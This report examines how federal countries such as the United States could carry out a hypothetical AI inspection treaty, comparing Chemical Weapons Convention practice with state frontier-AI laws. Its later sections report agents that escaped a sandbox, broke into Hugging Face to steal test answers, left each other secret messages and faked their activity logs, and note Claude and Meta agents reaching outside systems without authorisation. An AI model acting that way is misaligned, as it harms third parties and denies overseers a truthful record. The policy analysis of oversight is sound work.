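# State AI regulators in federal countries and the carrying out of an AI treaty

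## What a treaty's national authority does, and why federations complicate it

A national authority is the office that a country names to carry out a treaty at home and to deal with the international organisation that oversees it. Arms-control treaties that cover private industry depend on such offices, because an international organisation has no power of its own over a company inside a member country. A treaty on advanced AI built on the same pattern would also need national authorities to collect reports from AI companies, pass them on, let inspectors in and reply when another country asked whether a company was keeping the rules.

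That is harder to arrange in a federation, where a central government shares power with states or provinces. The most important case is the United States, where the binding laws on the most advanced AI models are those of California, New York and Illinois. These laws require companies to report serious incidents to state offices, and politicians in Washington are arguing over whether federal law should displace them. If the United States joined an AI treaty, its national authority's powers and access to information would depend on the outcome of that dispute. No AI treaty with inspections exists, so the best evidence about what a national authority needs comes from older treaties, above all the Chemical Weapons Convention.

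### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and also puts ordinary chemical plants under international watch, since many ingredients of a weapon have peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends the inspectors. The idea of a national authority comes from Article VII of the convention, which the OPCW publishes in full. Under that article each member country must:

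- adopt the measures needed to carry out the convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes", including criminal laws that bind private persons and companies;
- "designate or establish" a national authority as the focal point for liaison with the OPCW and the other members, and notify the OPCW of its choice when the convention takes effect for that country;
- inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

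These duties depend on one another. A national authority without legislation behind it can write to The Hague but has little to report, because no company has to answer its questions. The phrase about constitutional processes lets each country choose how to legislate, but every country must still do so.

Countries are free to design the office as they choose. The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments, describes two basic forms: a single body that does everything, or a liaison office between the OPCW and several departments. The OPCW notes elsewhere that one or two people inside a ministry can be enough where a country has little chemical industry. Britain gives the job to one department. *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, describes an office that both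 carries out the convention and gathers the data from companies. France splits the job among ministers. The foreign minister is the national authority and sends the declarations to The Hague, while the ministers of industry and defence compile them for the sites in their charge.

The model decree lists eleven functions, including licensing plants and controlling imports. Four would carry over to AI almost unchanged: collecting declarations from companies, forwarding them to the treaty organisation on time, receiving and escorting inspectors, and answering questions about compliance.

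The rules for Schedule 3 chemicals, one of the convention's three lists of controlled substances, show how detailed the first two tasks are. A country must declare every site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year. The declaration gives the owner, the address, the chemical, the purpose and a rough quantity. It is due within 90 days after the year ends, and plans for the coming year are due 60 days before that year begins. If a company adds production after that, the country must declare it at least five days before the work starts. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection. A national authority can meet these deadlines only if domestic law requires companies to give it the information earlier.

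### The American arrangement for chemicals

Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, the State Department is the U.S. national authority. The Secretary of State directs it, and it works with a group of other departments that includes Commerce, Defense and Energy. A 1999 executive order, reprinted in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, gave the Commerce Department most of the dealings with industry, including writing the declaration rules, obtaining warrants and restricting imports. As Commerce explained in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), the legal basis for this work is the 1998 act, which lets the federal government require private firms to submit declarations and admit OPCW inspectors.

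The State and Commerce Departments follow a single timetable for inspections. *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* sets out the current rules and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that handles the convention. The OPCW must notify the State Department at least 120 hours before its team reaches a plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical. The State Department sends written notice to the owner and the operator, within six hours if it can, and BIS immediately asks the plant whether it consents to the inspection. If four hours pass without consent, BIS seeks an administrative warrant from a court. The government should therefore know by about the tenth hour whether it needs a warrant. BIS staff usually arrive in the area a day or two after the OPCW's notice and lead the visit from then on. The visit consists of a briefing of up to three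 hours, an inspection of up to 24 hours, and a meeting on the preliminary findings within a day of the inspection's end.

Questions about compliance follow a similar route. A country that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification, directly or through the OPCW. The original American rules, the 1999 *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), gave a company five working days to send Commerce the information it needed for a reply. If the doubt persists, the country that raised it can request a "challenge inspection", and the OPCW has to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives.

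The 1998 act also addresses a fear AI companies would also have, that a foreign inspector might steal trade secrets. A company that can show its proprietary information was leaked may sue the United States for compensation, and the government has waived its immunity from such suits. The Secretary of State must refuse a visa to any current or former OPCW employee whose deliberate leak of American business secrets caused financial loss and led a court to hold the United States liable. A state government could perhaps offer the compensation, but it has no power to refuse visas.

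State governments have almost no role in the scheme. Inspectors must observe state and local safety rules at the plant, but federal officials receive the declarations, seek the warrants and meet the inspection team. Federal law applies directly to the company. The Supreme Court later read one criminal provision of the act narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but that case did not concern inspections.

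### What changes in a federation

In a federation, such as the United States, Canada, Australia or Germany, the constitution divides power between a central government and state governments, and the central government cannot abolish the states' powers by passing an ordinary law. Each of these federations normally acts as one country abroad, so the treaty binds the country as a whole and the treaty organisation writes to one office in the capital. But the power to make a company comply, or the knowledge of what the company has done, may lie with a state government that did not sign the treaty.

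A national authority can lack power for different reasons. In some federations, the constitution leaves certain subjects to the states, so the central government needs their cooperation or a constitutional amendment. In other cases, the central government could legislate but has not, and the states have done so instead. The United States looks much closer to the second case on frontier AI. Congress could legislate without a constitutional amendment, but it may not do so for a long time.

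A national authority with ample legal powers can also lack information. For example, a company might report an incident to a state office, which files the report and may be under a state confidentiality rule that limits whom it can tell. The country may then owe the treaty organisation a report on something that no one in the central government knows about.

France splits the work among five ministers and manages well enough, but it is a weaker precedent for federations than it looks, because French ministers belong to one government. If the industry minister delays a declaration, the prime minister can intervene. The US President has no such authority over a governor, and the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not order states to run federal programmes (the anti-commandeering rule). The OPCW's model decree allows for a liaison office that depends on other bodies, but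 it was written with departments of the same government in mind.

### Where AI diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are discussing an international AI framework more seriously than they were a year ago, but inspections are still some way off. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to spend no more than a year developing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A possible starting point would be agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to an AFP report published in The Express Tribune as *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*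 (2026).

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments hold makers to account. His speech, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), comes closest to the language of arms control, but he was still calling on others to negotiate. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July, and GDN Online reported that its purpose was discussion, not a treaty.

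On 9 November, two weeks before the Barbados summit, the French presidency published a joint declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and labels it a diplomatic statement. The signatories accept that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed alongside six countries and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. The United States did not sign.

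Neither Guterres's call nor the Paris Call creates an inspectorate or obliges any country to name a national authority. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a legally binding treaty, but it does not provide for inspectors either.

### An invented treaty as a test

Without a real treaty to examine, it helps to have a made-up one with definite numbers in it. The illustrative treaty used from here on is an invention. No government has proposed it. Each member country names one national authority and accepts three duties:

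- **Declaration.** The country declares to the treaty organisation every training run on its territory that uses more than 10^26 computing operations.
- **Incident reports.** The country reports serious AI incidents to the organisation within 72 hours.
- **Inspection.** The country admits the organisation's inspectors to a declared site on 120 hours' notice.

The treaty's figures come from American state laws, which use the threshold of 10^26 operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training a model, to decide which companies they cover as frontier developers. The 72-hour deadline comes from New York's act. That act applies the deadline to a company, but the treaty would apply it to a country, which has to hear from the company before it can tell anyone else.

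The 120 hours come from the chemical convention's Verification Annex, which governs inspections. That is the minimum notice before an inspection of sites that make Schedule 3 chemicals (Part VIII, paragraph 25) and of certain other chemical plants (Part IX, paragraph 21). For the more sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals, the minimum is 48 hours.

The test is fairly lenient because it covers companies already subject to the state laws and allows five days' notice, the longest period in the chemical inspection rules. Negotiators worried that a training run might finish or move to another data centre would probably want a shorter period. A country whose arrangements fail this test would also fail a stricter one, but passing it doesn't show that they would meet stricter requirements.

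### National authority, regulator, safety institute

Discussions of AI governance often confuse three different kinds of public body. A national authority exists because of a treaty and deals mainly with an international organisation. An AI regulator applies domestic law to companies. It takes their filings, investigates and, depending on the statute, fines them or takes them to court, and it may never deal with a foreign government. An AI safety institute studies models. Britain founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023 as a research body inside a government department. It tests advanced models and publishes its findings, but its founders gave it no power to compel companies.

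One office can hold more than one of these roles. Britain's chemical weapons authority deals with the treaty organisation in The Hague and collects data from industry, whereas in the United States the State Department deals with the organisation and the Commerce Department collects the data. Problems arise when a country gives an office the title but not the powers that the role needs.

Under the illustrative treaty, a safety institute named as the American national authority would understand a declared training run better than any diplomat, but it could not make a company declare one or open a data centre to inspectors. A state emergency office would receive incident reports from the developers its state's law covers, but it would have no authority to speak for the country or receive a foreign inspection team on its behalf. The State Department could handle correspondence from the day the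 treaty took effect, but it would have no declarations to forward, because no federal law requires frontier developers to make them. The closest equivalent to incident reports would be held by three state offices.

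## The state AI regulators of California, New York and Illinois

California's law came first, and New York and Illinois followed its design. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The laws apply to frontier developers, defined by a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and most duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

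All three laws require companies to report certain information to a state office. A national authority would also need to check whether those reports were true, and the state offices have far fewer tools for doing that.

### What California requires

Much of the information that SB 53 requires is public. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it guards unreleased model weights (the numbers set in training that make the model work) and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. No state official approves the framework or sets its thresholds, but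 a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. Companies may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

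California's act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a company that keeps a new model for its own staff does not yet have to publish a transparency report. Large developers must, however, send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and explains to the office in writing.

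Cal OES also receives the incident reports. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate police or public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES. The 15-day report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

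Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. A treaty would bind the country with respect to both kinds of developer.

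Two further provisions limit what the state might learn about federal work. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Other countries would probably be very interested in models built for the American military, but a state office may know little about them.

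### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws share the category of event that triggers a report. In California's wording, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or removal of those weights, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
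- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

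So most of the definition applies only after somebody has suffered harm. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the most capable model in the world. If nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft to Cal OES as a critical safety incident, though there may be no event that other members of an AI treaty would want to hear about more. Or suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, as an OpenAI agent did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. With no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

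That last item is the only part of the definition that works as an early warning, because it doesn't require any harm to have occurred. It is also the hardest for outsiders to apply. The developer is the first to judge whether a model deceived it and whether the episode "materially" raised the risk of catastrophe, and it does so using logs that the state doesn't have. If the developer concludes in good faith that the answer is no, it has no incident to report.

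The whistleblower protections in SB 53 define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include unauthorised access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. A lawyer could argue that stolen weights are themselves lost property. But that definition helps to determine which employees the act protects, and companies report incidents under the narrower one.

If the illustrative treaty used the state definition for its "serious AI incidents", its members would learn of disasters and some cases of deception, but not of most of the near misses that UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to be more open about.

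### New York's financial regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act creates an office with the power to make rules inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office was a late addition. The original bill would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety plan open to the state's Attorney General. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version sends developers' reports to the new office instead, partly to bring the law into line with California's.

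Choosing a financial regulator makes some sense because the department already receives notice of cybersecurity incidents from banks and insurers within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for critical safety incidents. Reports must contain the same four items that California requires, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline. A report due in three days will often reach officials while they can still respond to the incident, although the company may not yet understand what went wrong.

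New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists its main contents as the business's identity, its principal place of business, its New York offices and, for privately held companies, the entities that own 5 per cent or more. Fees on the developers pay for the office. This steady income matters because a regulator that can hire engineers without waiting for the state budget has some chance of understanding what companies send it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which gives the sponsor's account of the act before the final amendment, says the office will publish an annual report on AI safety.

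New York's Attorney General enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. When Hochul first signed it in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further than California or New York on checking compliance. Under SB 315, incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so the official who brings cases in court learns of incidents directly. From 2028, the law also requires a yearly outside audit.

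| Law | Signed | Where incident reports go | What else it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Final amendment 27 March 2026 | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Disclosure statements from large developers, and fees to fund the office |
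| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Yearly outside audits from 2028 |

### Receiving reports and inspecting companies

A company can meet every reporting duty in these laws without a state official seeing any of its computers. For a national authority, collecting reports would be only the first step. The American chemical weapons scheme combines company declarations with a power to inspect plants.

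The states do not have declarations of training runs. New York's disclosure statement gives two of the details found in a chemical declaration, the owner and the address. California's transparency report gives the purpose, but the company publishes it when it deploys the model, which may be months after the training run ended, and need not say how much computing it used or which data centre did the work. An official in Sacramento could make a decent list of frontier developers from public sources, but a list of training runs would be much harder to make.

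California and the illustrative treaty both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but they count operations differently. California includes the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material changes, while the treaty counts each training run separately. A company could therefore be a frontier developer under state law without having a run large enough to declare under the treaty.

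California's offices differ in their power to obtain documents. The Attorney General can serve subpoenas and has served them on OpenAI. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports it receives, but does not let it compel companies to answer follow-up questions or hand over the unredacted documents they must keep for five years. Cal OES might try to rely on a general California statute that allows heads of state departments to issue investigative subpoenas, though nothing in SB 53 suggests this. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to prescribe what a report must contain, and perhaps to require supporting records. The extent of its power will depend on the rules it writes and on whether a developer challenges them.

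No provision of SB 53 lets an official enter a company's premises. The sponsor of New York's law said the new office would enforce the act, make rules, charge fees and publish a yearly report, none of which requires entering a company's premises. The Department of Financial Services sends examiners into banks under banking law, but that law does not cover a company merely because it trains AI models. Police in any state can search a building with a criminal warrant, but they need evidence of a crime, and a routine treaty inspection involves no suspicion. The chemical weapons scheme uses an administrative warrant instead, for which Congress had to pass a statute.

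New York is clearly ahead in rulemaking. Cal OES may adopt regulations under SB 53 only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to comply by meeting the federal standard, but it violates SB 53 if it falls short of that standard.

This narrow power could be useful if Congress passed a law to carry out the illustrative treaty and required companies to report incidents to Washington within 48 hours. Cal OES could designate that law without waiting for the California legislature, and developers could then file one report instead of two. The federal law would not have to provide for sharing anything with California, so Cal OES might stop receiving reports itself. But the state's Attorney General could still sue a large developer that had opted for the federal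 standard and then failed to report.

Changing the definitions is harder. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to them each year, taking account of international standards and of whether an outsider could verify that a company is covered, which an arms-control negotiator would also ask. But the department can only recommend changes, and its required review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which arguably needs the most work.

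SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The state relies heavily on insiders to detect false statements. The act protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues with authority over the matter. International organisations are not on that list, so this part of the law might not protect an employee who went straight to treaty inspectors. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES does not have to review their reports.

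Illinois's audits come closest to a routine check on companies' own accounts, but their value depends on the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). By contrast, the OPCW's inspectors do not need a plant's goodwill to return the following year.

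Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) read these laws more generously in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence first, because governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and, in their view, empowers public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

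The statute supports the first half of that description better than the second. Companies must disclose a good deal that they could once keep private, and the Attorney General can hold them to the frameworks they publish. But most of the verifying depends on employees, outside critics and lawsuits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Their advice may carry some weight in the state government, since one of them, Michael Chen, has since moved to Cal OES. Another has moved to Anthropic.

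### The first year in California

Of the three states, only California has much of a record so far. Cal OES has opened an online portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers can confidentially file incident reports and summaries of their internal-use assessments. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the reports go to an office with technical staff.

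It is harder to find out what has been submitted through the portal. SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. It may show how often companies report incidents, which would be useful, but a national authority could not reconstruct any individual incident from it.

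An early dispute over SB 53 showed that compliance can depend on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong cyber abilities with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this model had. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

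I would not read much into who was right, because both sides were interpreting a standard that OpenAI had written and could revise. SB 53 gives no regulator the job of deciding what such a standard means. An outside group, working from published documents, raised the problem. A treaty needs one standard for every company and country, or its members cannot compare what they are told.

California's most forceful action has come from its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who in August 2026 opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued the company on 16 November. The complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges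 that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported both sides. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI withheld anything it was required to produce.

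Whoever wins, the delay is a problem for a treaty. Around seven weeks passed between that subpoena and the lawsuit, and Bonta was still complaining that he did not know the full range of incidents. By contrast, the original American chemical weapons rules gave a company five working days to answer the Commerce Department. A subpoena is meant for building a legal case, and a determined company can contest it for a long time.

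Bonta also relied on older law. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not the penalty section of SB 53. The older statutes have one obvious attraction, since SB 53's penalty section offers only a fine and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from risky practices. California's strongest legal tool against a frontier developer may therefore be a law that is not specific to AI.

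### Newsom's executive order and the November recommendations

The summer's incidents also persuaded Newsom that SB 53 was too weak. On 18 September 2026 he issued Executive Order N-9-26 (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). A governor cannot rewrite a statute by order, so the order left companies' duties unchanged. It directed the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up work on two laws that Newsom had signed the week before. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

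The order also asked the agency, in consultation with Cal OES and a panel of experts, how to change the law in four respects:

- place a verification organisation inside each frontier company's labs to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- require verification of companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that such an organisation deems adequate;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
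- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack.

The request for a wider definition is a fairly clear sign that Newsom doubted the existing one would cover such events. The kill switch was a reversal, since he had vetoed a bill containing one two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Kuang also reported that Newsom was now suggesting a special session of the legislature.

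The recommendations came out on 18 November and go beyond what the order asked for. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and developers should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. State officials should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

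Some of the less dramatic proposals would matter more to a treaty. One, listed by Lost Coast Outpost, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Under the illustrative treaty's 72-hour rule, the federal government would then have at least a day to receive the report and pass it on, if the company's deadline and the country's started at the same time. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This would make the state keep figures on computing, which the present law does not, though developers would still not have to declare every large training run.

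To guard against friendly auditors, the panel also recommended that California license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or lack the expertise. It asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that labs could no longer pick their own. Under its proposals, whistleblower protection would also cover contractors and former employees.

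If the legislature adopted all this, California would have its own standards, fast reports and people regularly inside the labs. That would go far beyond the law in force and come much closer to what a national authority needs. But the people inside the labs would still be private verifiers. They could tell the state whether a company's account of a model was accurate, but a foreign inspection team would need a government official with legal authority to bring it into the lab.

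Newsom's term is ending, so the proposals now depend on the legislature and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He did not mention the baseline standards or auditor licensing in that pledge.

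## Whether state incident reports would reach a treaty body

News of an AI incident can pass from a company through a state office to a treaty organisation only if state law requires a report, the report contains enough to be useful, and the office is free to share it. Even then, the news may arrive too late. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case because other countries would certainly have wanted to hear about it and the public record is unusually full.

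### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

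The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August. Only one of the two models had already been publicly released. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

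In late August METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published more detail. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported their main findings: the agents had left secret messages for one another, around 1,200 of them had found the message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and they had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are important to the legal question.

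### Whether state law required a report

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, so one analysis covers all three, though New York's act was not yet in force in July. Arnold and Llerena found that the three parts of the definition requiring actual harm plainly did not apply. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, though an ordinary reader would surely call the episode a loss of control.

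That leaves the part on deception, which sets three conditions, all of which must hold.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may only have been using every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs are strong evidence that they had. Logs exist so that people can see what a system has done, and falsifying one looks like deception on almost any definition.

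The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. But the wording excludes only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's was designed to bring out hacking skill in a closed environment. The text better supports Arnold and Llerena's view that the exclusion probably did not apply.

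The hardest condition to meet is that the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, since a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. They also noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk a little, and that the law can't have been meant to cover all of them. A regulator who wanted a report could still have made a respectable argument that the condition was met. The agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. The condition also concerns an increase in risk, so the harm need not have happened yet.

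At the 10 August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's regulator, Cal OES, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings about the logs. After they did, the office took much the same position in a reply that Mission Local printed on 9 September. A spokesperson said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

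The office is right that if every stolen password at an AI company produced a report, the few reports that mattered would be harder to find. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the design choices that California still has to make. But this concern is a weak answer to the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face was the victim of an AI company's own models, and a definition could easily include that while leaving out ordinary break-ins to an AI company's computers.

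There is also some evidence that California legislators have paid little attention to the deception test. The State Assembly's background paper summarised SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only part of the definition that might have applied to the incident legislators were meeting to discuss. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

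### How governments found out anyway

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did investigate and later sue OpenAI, and neither step depended on an incident report. The suit accuses OpenAI of making agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Both inquiries followed OpenAI's own announcement.

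An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, so some federal officials may have known fairly early. But SB 53 did not require that contact, and a country that has promised other countries a report can't rely on companies to volunteer the information.

Other incidents besides the one at Hugging Face also fell outside SB 53, according to Mission Local. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident. In early September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking. The German case is the most awkward for a treaty because the victim was in another country, whose government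 would have had the strongest claim to be told.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It also wanted the law to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the company had backed SB 53 only after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks eighteen days before OpenAI did.

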